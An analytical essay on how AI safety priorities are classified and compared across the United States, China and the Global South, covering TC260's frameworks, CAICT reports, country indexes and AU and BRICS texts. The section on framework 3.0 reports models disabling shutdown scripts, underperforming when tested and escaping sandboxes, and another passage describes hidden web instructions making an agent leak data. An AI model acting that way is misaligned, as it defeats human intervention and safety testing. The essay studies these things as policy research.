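The first passage comes from the 2024 technical document by TC260, the Chinese standards committee, which lists content that harms "national unity and/or social stability" among the main risks. A Chinese coder would file it under content safety. A coder using the American list would have no obvious category for it. They might choose "poor reliability", because a model that produces banned content is not performing as Chinese rules require, or "dangerous capabilities", because that category includes persuasion. Siddiqui and colleagues mention Chinese rules on algorithms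 that can sway public opinion as a sign that China may come to worry about mass persuasion. A passage about political control would then count as evidence of a concern that the two countries share.

The second passage, from the Global AI Governance Initiative, says that "no country should be left behind". The closest American category, bias and discrimination, covers biased outputs of AI systems, not which countries have the systems. The Chinese standard on generative AI has no obvious place for the passage either, because it regulates companies' services. The passage does fit two other Chinese schemes, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a class for societal risks, and an index from Fudan University in Shanghai, which measures inclusiveness.

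Some schemes from outside the United States also lack a category for access. Whether a scheme has one depends on its purpose. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's list has a category for the centralization of power, which is a closely related subject. The Initiative found that this category was among the least covered in AGORA's documents, but most of those documents are American, so the finding is little evidence of other governments' concerns.

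The think tank CAICT tests whether Chinese models give out information about hazardous chemicals, and files this under content security as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order called for assessing how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already do, for instance with the internet. A researcher using a Chinese scheme could file American passages on chemical weapons under banned content and miss the issue of how much AI adds, so either country's categories can distort the other's documents.

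### Definitions from the EU, OECD and G7

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab and colleagues studied places that have no leading AI developer of their own. They searched 101 laws, guidelines and other documents for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They based their definition of general-purpose AI largely on the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and took their definition of a serious incident from the OECD.

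Only the EU's definitions included all six features of general-purpose AI that the researchers looked for, and only the EU had general AI laws with binding provisions in all four areas. Schwab and colleagues warn that the EU's strong result may "reflect the framework's provenance, as much as the instrument's content". They tried to compensate by setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does and by accepting definitions of narrower classes, such as generative AI. They also repeated the main analysis without the twelve documents that qualified only through a narrower definition, and found the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that one inclusion rule produced the findings, but it doesn't show what researchers would have found with a framework designed in Nairobi or Brasília.

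Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and sent written reports to experts on the other seventeen. These checks can catch a missed law and sometimes show that a category is misleading. All five of Japan's documents, for instance, count as non-binding guidance or strategy, but a Japanese expert explained that recipients of a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". Equating legal force with practical force would make Japan look far more permissive than it is.

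The team describes several other limits. No member read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough to work without AI-assisted translation. They checked the translations by translating passages back and consulting experts on any differences. They coded what documents require, not what companies and regulators do. Their definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so a duty to report a near miss does not count.

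Schwab and colleagues cover only the prevention of harm, which is the most important limit when looking for missing priorities. They acknowledge that many governments care more about securing a fair share of AI's benefits, through computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. A government could publish a long strategy on all three and still have an empty row in the results. South Africa's row, however, is empty because the researchers found no qualifying document there, which an expert confirmed. The government had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

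### Country indexes from different regions

Country indexes turn categories into scores, so a country's rank depends partly on who chose the categories. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continues a project that research institutes in Beijing began in 2023. The index's first edition ranked the United States narrowly ahead of China, according to Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance* (2024). The Fudan index ranked them in the same order in July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

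The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) comes from a research centre in South Africa, with Canadian and British funding. It used country-level researchers to collect the evidence, and ranked the United States 27th and China 42nd, four places below Nigeria. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group, rates countries on democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest.

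| Index | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE, first edition (2024) | 14 | 1st | 2nd |
| Fudan (2026) | 40 | 1st | 2nd |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) | 135 | 27th | 42nd |
| CAIDP (2025) | 80 | Not among the leaders | Not among the leaders |

These ranks are not directly comparable, because it is easier to come second out of 14 than out of 135. The United States is ahead of China in all three indexes that give both positions. No countries come between them in the two Chinese indexes, while 14 do in the Global Index.

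The choice of indicators probably explains much of this. The Fudan index includes a country's AI capability, which helps the two leading developers. It also counts the supply of open-weight models (which anyone can download), models' abilities in different languages, and help with digital infrastructure for the Global South. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance presents these additions as a way to include the Global South's perspective. They also reward things the Chinese government promotes, and China did best on inclusiveness.

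The Global Index gives 60% of the weight to AI policy, 10% to civil society's involvement and 30% to "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law and access to public information. Readers can use the published scores, which are out of 100, to calculate where the gap between the two countries comes from.

| Part of the index | Weight | United States | China | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
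| AI policy | 60% | 51.1 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Civil society | 10% | 48.1 | 33.3 | 1.5 |
| Enabling conditions | 30% | 73.0 | 48.5 | 7.3 |

The two countries are almost tied on AI policy itself. More than four-fifths of the gap between them comes from conditions that are mostly not about AI. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to Chinese AI rules, although the rule of law is relevant to whether citizens can challenge those rules.

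Adams and colleagues then apply a penalty if they find credible evidence that a government has used AI in unacceptably risky ways, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. They gave their researchers the EU AI Act's list of unacceptable uses as a reference. Judging by the published figures, the penalty cut the American score by about 7% and the Chinese score by about 10%. Without it, China would have scored 48.4, above Nigeria's 45.9. They acknowledge that the penalty may lower open countries' scores more because their abuses are easier to document.

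Local researchers can search in their own languages, which makes an index less likely to miss documents, but they still have to answer a common questionnaire. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the index's methodology, drew on consultations with regional partners and a review of existing frameworks, so people outside the usual centres had some say in the categories. The index measures workers' rights and linguistic diversity, which are not among the eight risks in the US-China comparison.

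Its broader categories also help check South Africa's empty row. The country scored only 10.8 for AI policy, compared with 43.7 for civil society. The lack of official policy therefore seems real, but anyone who looked only at government documents would miss a fairly active public debate.

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that the AGILE Index is more valuable for revealing gaps than for ranking countries. Finding gaps is a better use of any index, but it works only for the areas the index measures.

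### Whether a comparison needs common categories

A good objection to all this is that comparison requires common categories. If researchers described each country only in its own terms, they could not say whether two governments fear the same thing. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines existing lists of AI risks into one classification, argues for a shared framework because the lists differ so much. A short list can also suit a study's purpose. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted subjects for talks, and American officials are unlikely to negotiate over which political speech Chinese models should block.

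That defence is weaker for equal access. Siddiqui and colleagues note that both governments supported a 2024 United Nations resolution that acknowledged digital divides. Access was therefore a plausible subject for talks, but the coders had no risk category for it.

Common categories can draw on the concerns of every country being compared. Siddiqui and colleagues had already added "dangerous capabilities" to AGORA's risks and could have added political content and equal access in the same way. Researchers could first read a sample of documents from each country, add a category for any recurring concern, and then code every country's documents with the combined list. American documents would probably score low on social stability and Chinese ones high, and readers could see the difference.

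Researchers can also count the passages that fit no category. Adams and colleagues let their researchers report risky government uses of AI under "Others" when no listed type applied. A comparison could add this option for every risk and publish the share of each country's passages placed there. If 5% of American passages and 40% of Chinese ones had no category, leaving them out would make each remaining category's share look about 5% larger than it should for the United States and about 67% larger for China. With the published shares, readers would know to distrust a direct comparison of the two countries.

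Longer lists give coders more chances to disagree, and categories with only a handful of passages give unstable results. Giving important passages two labels would avoid some of these problems. A passage on hazardous chemicals could carry the common label "dangerous capabilities" and the original Chinese one, "content security". Researchers could count the first label to compare countries and use the second to see which other dangers the Chinese authors grouped with hazardous chemicals.

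## AI safety priorities in Chinese-language sources

Even an accurately translated and classified passage can mislead readers who do not know how much authority its author has. The Communist Party sets the direction of Chinese AI policy, and state bodies turn it into laws, regulations and standards. Think tanks and scholars advise them, sometimes in texts that look official. A warning about loss of control matters far more in a Party resolution than in a professor's essay, but a study that only counts documents gives both the same weight.

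### How much authority each document has

Party resolutions and speeches by President Xi Jinping carry the most political weight. State bodies have to follow them, even though they are not laws. The resolutions and speeches rarely go into detail. The Third Plenum's 2024 resolution, for example, deals with AI oversight in one sentence.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has still not passed a general AI law. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, they added a passage on AI that created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

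The State Council, China's cabinet, and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issue regulations, including the 2023 rules on generative AI. These are also binding, and they are the best guide to what the government enforces.

Most standards are voluntary, but regulators rely on them. The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260, is looser guidance. In *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV News, the law scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, even though compliance is voluntary.

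Think tanks and scholars have no formal power at all. The table shows what each kind of document can tell a researcher.

| Document | Typical author | Force | Good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party resolution, leader's speech | Central Committee, Xi Jinping | Political | Overall direction |
| Law | National People's Congress | Binding | Settled national policy |
| Regulation | State Council, CAC | Binding | What officials enforce |
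| Standard or framework | TC260 | Mostly voluntary | What regulators may soon expect of companies |
| Think-tank report | CAICT | None | Advice that officials receive |
| Scholar's essay or draft law | Academics | None | The range of expert debate |

Two groups of legal scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, have each written a model AI law. AI Safety in China describes new proposals about extreme risks that both groups published in early 2026. The academy's group wants developers to monitor their models for loss of control and to prevent "catastrophic crises". An English summary that calls the academy group's proposal "China's draft AI law" would misrepresent scholars' work as a government bill.

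Zhou Hui, who leads the academy's group, goes further in an essay that AI Safety in China summarises, arguing that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival. But Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, casts doubt on the influence of such work. It describes a government that has become much more cautious about AI rules while academics continue to argue intensely.

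More authoritative documents tend to be less detailed. The Party resolution, which has the most authority, is the least detailed, while a standards committee can describe dozens of dangers without committing the government to act on any of them.

### The main priorities

Control of political content is arguably the top priority. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that it has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a smaller part.

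Officials connect content with social stability and national security. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six categories of AI risk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that Chen listed political security first. Chen warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio, video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

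National security also includes access to technology. The third version of TC260's framework lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk because they can cut China off from chips and software. The same list includes data leaks and faulty models. Few English-speaking researchers would classify a trade restriction as an AI safety issue, but a coder who left it out would omit one of the risks on TC260's list.

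The government also wants AI adopted quickly. Its "AI+" plan aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), but the same sentence makes preventing risk its starting point and goal. A researcher who quoted only half of the sentence could make China appear to favor either innovation or safety. Sheehan and Singer judge that the government currently gives development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions.

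Protection of minors receives less attention abroad but is already a legal requirement in China. The 2023 rules require providers to prevent children from becoming overly dependent on generative AI. TC260's priorities for 2026 include standards for services that imitate human companions. The second version of its framework lists emotional dependence on AI and weaker independent learning as risks.

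Chinese documents treat the misuse of AI for weapons unevenly. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". This appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to single out that danger, according to AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats do not mention risks from AI. Other Chinese government bodies have warned about AI in the biological and nuclear fields, so the white paper alone does not show the full range of the government's concerns. It may emphasize chemicals because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

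Cyberattacks get more practical attention. Early in 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw, which can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned about it on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency centre described how instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide that drew over a million views on one social network. TC260 then drafted advice on installing, configuring and removing the program. Perhaps the agencies acted within weeks because people were already using the software.

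### A warning that disappeared

Chinese standards addressed loss of control before the framework existed. TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI contained the clause on long-term risks, under which providers should treat self-replicating models with caution. The committee then began turning that document into a national standard, but the first public draft, in May 2024, omitted the warning.

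A likely explanation is that the warning did not suit a national standard, which regulators use to assess companies. An inspector can check whether a provider filters its training data, but cannot easily test whether it has followed an instruction to "treat with caution." Officials are less likely to have lost interest in the subject, because TC260 returned to the danger four months later in a document better suited to it.

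Reading only one version could also mislead a researcher. The February document includes a Chinese standard on self-replicating AI, but the May draft contains no sign that the committee had considered it.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. The document divided risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased data or decisions that nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use, such as deepfakes and help with nuclear or biochemical weapons. "Derivative" risks are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, heavy electricity use and, in the extreme case, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Geopolitechs compares this version to a declaration because it set out goals and principles but gave little practical instruction.

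Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with nearly thirty risks and more than thirty measures for the different stages of developing and using AI. Sheehan and Singer identify three main changes in its account of risk:

- TC260 discussed the dangers of open-weight models for the first time, including the possibility that criminals would retrain them for harmful purposes.
- The section on jobs became much more direct, and said that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly.
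- The discussion of catastrophic risk became more detailed. TC260 warned that extremists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data.

Version 2.0 added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which put human control first and said that people should keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and a single control for stopping a system. Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by a system's intelligence, application and scale. Under this scheme, the same model would need stricter safeguards in a power grid than in a video game.

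Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote that AI had by then moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The new version has separate sections on agents, on robots and other AI with a physical body, and on AI's effects on cybersecurity. The section on agents covers stolen credentials, poisoned tools and corrupted memory, and the one on physical AI includes robots that injure people and failures that spread through a group of machines. An appendix on managing the risks of agents fills about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

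Version 3.0 also treats loss of control more concretely. Version 1.0 listed it as the most extreme of several social effects. In version 3.0, TC260 also places it among the technical faults of models and describes reported cases. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a restricted environment into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour could defeat both human intervention and safety testing.

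The preface describes AI as beginning to improve itself recursively, and says people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Elsewhere, TC260 calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. These passages are much closer to the concerns of English-speaking AI safety researchers than the phrase "social stability" suggests.

But the framework is still advisory. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. If officials cannot yet test routinely for those faults, they probably cannot test for deception either.

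All three versions of the framework have official English texts, so language alone cannot explain why a comparison would miss them. A study that collects only binding rules would exclude the framework in either language. The table of contents in the English version of 3.0 translates the same Chinese word for the third group of risks (衍生) as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. A program that matched risks to countermeasures by their English names would fail to connect the two headings.

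### A medium-to-low priority

The framework shows that its drafters take loss of control seriously, but not how they would rank it against other risks. In a report released on 24 November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, proposed setting priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. According to AI Safety in China, the report gives top priority to serious harms that already occur. It rates data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a "medium-low" priority because it would be extremely severe but is unlikely soon.

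This ranking depends heavily on the method. If an analyst scores severity, likelihood and maturity from 1 to 5 and adds the scores, loss of control might get 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 7. A chatbot leak might get 2, 5 and 5, for a total of 12, and rank well above it. An analyst who multiplied probability by harm could reach the opposite result. If loss of control has a 0.1% chance of causing a million units of harm, its expected harm is 1,000 units, compared with 50 for a leak that has a 50% chance of causing 100. These numbers are invented, but a low rank need not mean that CAICT considers the danger small. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

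The report is strong evidence that CAICT, an influential institution, put present dangers first. To support its concern about cyberattacks, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed them before.

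The ranking may already be out of date. On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark with a category for frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the first results of the year concerned agents that run on personal devices, and the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories. Adding a danger to a list of tests takes much less work than testing for it and publishing the results, so the benchmark is only modest evidence of a change in priorities.

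### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi* (求是), printed a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, to mean only a "burst" of intelligence.

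The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. It comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, though Qing Yuan introduces it as more alarming than these. Much of the rest is about unequal access to AI, slow and fragmented international rules, and the damage done by export controls. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

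*Qiushi* is a journal of Party theory and cannot issue orders. The page gives no position or institution for Qing Yuan, so it is hard to tell who approved the warning or how much it commits anyone to. Qing Yuan quotes a sentence about the rapid pace of AI innovation from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and TC260 opens framework 3.0 with the same sentence. Both texts also contain an identical passage on building laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays under human control. The shared wording is probably agreed official language. TC260 also mentions risks to human survival, but only in a list of dangers that call for prompt action, and it does not mention an intelligence explosion. The commitment to human control therefore looks like settled policy, while Qing Yuan's account of how control might fail could be the journal's own.

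Party publications do not all take this line. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published three scholars' views for readers' "reference" in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. One of them, Yang Jianlei, described AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own, and counted panic about machines replacing people among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic mistakes. At the start of the year, however, the *People's Daily* had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and the AI scientist Zeng Yi. The Party press has left the discussion open, so quoting one of these articles as "the Party's view" means choosing a side.

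A keyword search can also overstate the evidence by counting the same warning twice. Eleven days after the essay appeared, Qiushi's website published a shortened version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), with the same sentence about human survival.

### Concordia AI's findings and CnAISDA's role

Concordia AI published a new edition of its annual report on AI safety in China on 14 July 2026. It also tests models, and its results bear on whether Chinese concern has made AI safer. In May, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold, as several models crossed an important threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so changes in the tests might explain part of that rise. Still, the split in the May results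 is what one would expect if developers work hardest on dangers that regulators already ask about.

The newsletter also reports that in March 2026 TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety, which it had previously handled alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the cybersecurity emergency centre, a police research institute and a government security testing centre. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, but the six priorities TC260 published days later were risk grading, assessments of companies' safety capability, human-like companion services, agents, safeguards, and data protection. Some of these standards could reduce the danger of losing control of an agent, but none is specifically about catastrophic risk.

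CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly represents China abroad. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The British institute employs its own staff to test models, while CnAISDA's members do such work under their own names. A researcher who compared the two institutes directly could easily conclude that China does almost no safety testing.

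CnAISDA's international role may also be shrinking. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAIO), an international body that China was setting up, would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. Later evidence supports this prediction. WAIO was founded in Shanghai in 2026, and both Qing Yuan's essay and the framework's principle on international cooperation name it as a platform without mentioning CnAISDA. The two bodies may still divide the work, with scientists meeting through one and governments through the other.

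### Whether the concern is sincere

Some observers think Chinese concern about frontier risk is real and growing, while others cite the same documents to argue that safety language mostly serves state control or diplomacy.

Sheehan and Singer make the best case that TC260's concern about AI safety is real. They argue that TC260 writes its framework mainly for Chinese officials and companies. It released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. The first version led to a plan for new standards within four months, and ten days after releasing the second, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. That much follow-up work would be unusual for a document written for show.

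Some evidence also suggests a diplomatic purpose. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the official news agency Xinhua, presents the earlier versions as putting China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The third version also appeared shortly before Xi visited Washington, but the timing is weak evidence because each version came out during that year's cybersecurity week.

Expert and official concern can differ, as at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2025 one of its expert committees published a report, led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that warned of threats to "even human survival". It proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models. The official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. AI Safety in China concludes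 that experts, not political leaders, were still driving the discussion at the conference.

A year before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that humanity should always control AI, as AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* reports. Lee responds to such statements by asking who would control it. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group focused on technological competition with China, and sees the main Chinese debate as between control and speed. The security ministry and the CAC want to preserve the Party's command of information and social order, while the economic planning agency and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. Lee accepts that China has a community concerned with frontier risk, but thinks it has much less power than either camp. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated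 slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

That reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government could fear loss of control and still reject a foreign company's proposal that it thought would keep China behind. The two motives are also harder to separate in official texts because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

The motives may not be separate. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government preoccupied with its own authority could therefore sincerely fear such systems and fund research into preventing them. It might still care less about dangers that do not threaten its authority.

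New evidence can separate the two readings only if it is much likelier under one than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | real concern) / P(evidence | display)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that leaders' concern about human control of AI is real rather than for display. A leader might have a 90% chance of giving a speech about human control if the concern is real and an 80% chance if it is for display. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the speech raises the probability of real concern from 50% to only about 53%. Further speeches would add even less, because officials reuse the same phrases. A binding rule that made companies test for loss of control might have a 40% chance of being adopted if the concern is real and a 5% chance if it is not. That likelihood ratio is 8, so the rule would raise the probability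 from 50% to about 89%.

By this standard, it would be informative if Chinese law required testing for frontier risks, if CAICT published results from its new tests, or if a Chinese regulator delayed a model for reasons unrelated to political content. The sceptics' case would be stronger if the warnings appeared only when foreigners were watching, faded after a diplomatic meeting, or were firmer in English than in Chinese. The *Qiushi* essay is slight evidence against the sceptics, since it was written in Chinese for a Party readership.

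The evidence suggests that Chinese scientists and standards writers are genuinely concerned about AI safety. TC260 has added detail to its guidance every year, and the latest version describes specific failures that would embarrass any AI industry. Sceptics are right that enforcement still puts political content first and that China has yet to impose a clear duty on developers to prevent loss of control.

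### Two errors in English

English-language sources can make Chinese concern look more official than it is. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that "the Chinese government issued" framework 3.0. Xinhua's Chinese notice names TC260 as the issuer, working under the CAC's guidance. The English is not exactly false, because the committee belongs to the state standards system. But someone who read only China Daily's sentence could mistake a committee's voluntary guidance for a government decision and treat its passages on self-improving AI as commitments.

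Al-Maamari's 2025 comparison emphasizes social stability, which fits China's binding rules, but it leaves out risks that Chinese standard-setters had already described. Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, available in English since September 2024, warned that AI could spread knowledge of weapons and move beyond human control.

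## AI safety priorities in the Global South

English readers can obtain the main AI policy texts from the Global South more easily than Chinese technical standards. The African Union, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the countries at India's 2026 AI summit all published theirs in English. These texts contain far more about unequal access to AI and dependence on foreign technology than about frontier risk. A comparison limited to frontier risk will include little from them, and people disagree about whether that means it omits any safety priorities.

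Comparisons of civilian AI policy also miss much of what these governments want on autonomous weapons, because governments discuss those mainly in disarmament talks.

### The African Union's strategy

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a meeting in Accra. The strategy lists ten main risks in four groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
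| Environment | Carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste |
| AI systems | Bias; misuse of personal data |
| Social structure | Wider gender gaps; job losses; the "AI divide"; infringement of intellectual property |
| African values | Disinformation and hate speech; threats to democracy and human rights; loss of indigenous knowledge |

Many of these would also appear in a European document, but the last group is more distinctive. The drafters fear that technology from outside Africa could undermine national sovereignty, and that AI systems could appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. In a later chapter, they describe the spread of generative models in English as a threat to African cultures and languages because it favours the worldview of richer countries. Better test scores in Swahili would not fully remove that threat, since a model can produce fluent Swahili and still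 reflect a foreign worldview.

The shortage of computing power is listed as an "inhibitor" rather than a risk, along with patchy internet use, scarce data and too few skilled developers. The AI divide is listed as a risk because unequal access could deepen inequality and make Africa less competitive. A researcher coding only the section on risks would therefore record the inequality but miss the shortage of computing power behind it.

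The strategy also has a section on AI safety and security, which a safety researcher might read first. It starts by defining these narrowly, as preventing unauthorised access and data leaks and quickly finding and containing any breach. It then lists three kinds of threat: online crime, such as fraud and child abuse images; damage to politics from synthetic media; and physical danger as AI enters infrastructure and military systems. A footnote to this list cites a British government paper on generative AI. Someone who coded only this section could conclude that African and British governments worry about much the same things. They would miss the AI divide and the loss of indigenous knowledge, which appear in the strategy's risk list nearly thirty pages earlier.

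UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support for the strategy, so that list is not purely African either. But people from many African governments and regional bodies also contributed, and the concerns about sovereignty and indigenous knowledge are hard to attribute to foreign influence.

The ten risks don't include loss of control or help with biological weapons. But the African Union does call for African-led research on both short-term and long-term risks, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence on the subject. Its strategy also cites a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which asks governments to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. A researcher coding the strategy could reasonably classify this as loss of control, but the commission framed human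 control as a matter of rights, which is different from predicting that advanced systems will resist correction.

### The BRICS statement

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members) issued a statement on AI governance with 21 headings. The first three cover the central role of the United Nations, cooperation between governments and other groups, and digital sovereignty and the right to development. The next six cover competition, data, access to technology, intellectual property, open-source AI and standards. Safety comes 19th, after jobs, education and bias. The order is not a formal ranking, but the leaders also gave safety only one paragraph.

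That paragraph mentions "both immediate and long-term risks". Its examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. Another point, on the public interest, calls for humans to keep ultimate authority over AI.

The 20th point is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). English-speaking safety researchers usually connect AGI with loss of control, but BRICS leaders warn that it could increase inequality and create new kinds of technological dependence if a few actors controlled it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made a similar point at the summit. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* reports that he also warned against AI as a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires". A coder relying on a keyword search for AGI could easily file the passage under frontier risk and miss the harm that BRICS leaders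 describe.

Several other concerns get about as much space as safety. The leaders fear that fake content could manipulate public opinion and incite social unrest, a concern similar to China's about social stability. They worry that people who rely too heavily on AI may become worse at thinking for themselves. They also object to technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. A Western coding scheme would probably classify this last objection as trade policy.

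The statement is imperfect evidence of what the Global South wants, because China and Russia also had to agree to it. Its strong support for the United Nations could reflect their views as much as those of Brazil or Ethiopia. It is most useful alongside texts that China did not help to write, such as the African Union's strategy, which contains many of the same concerns about sovereignty, jobs and access.

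Neither the BRICS leaders' text nor the African Union's deals specifically with the people who prepare data for AI models. The BRICS text comes closest, mentioning working conditions and the growth of digital platforms. On labour, the African Union's list of risks covers only the jobs that AI might replace. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, describes how Kenyan data labellers faced harassment, union-busting and exposure to graphic material. Companies send most of this work to the Global South, and the institute argues that supposedly global AI policies do not regulate it.

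### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI resources, but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Under the theme "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry. They do not name any specific danger from an unsafe system. They encourage retraining for workers but do not say how many people might need it or why.

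The signatories commit to little in the text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, usually before the name of a new platform or set of principles that they "take note of".

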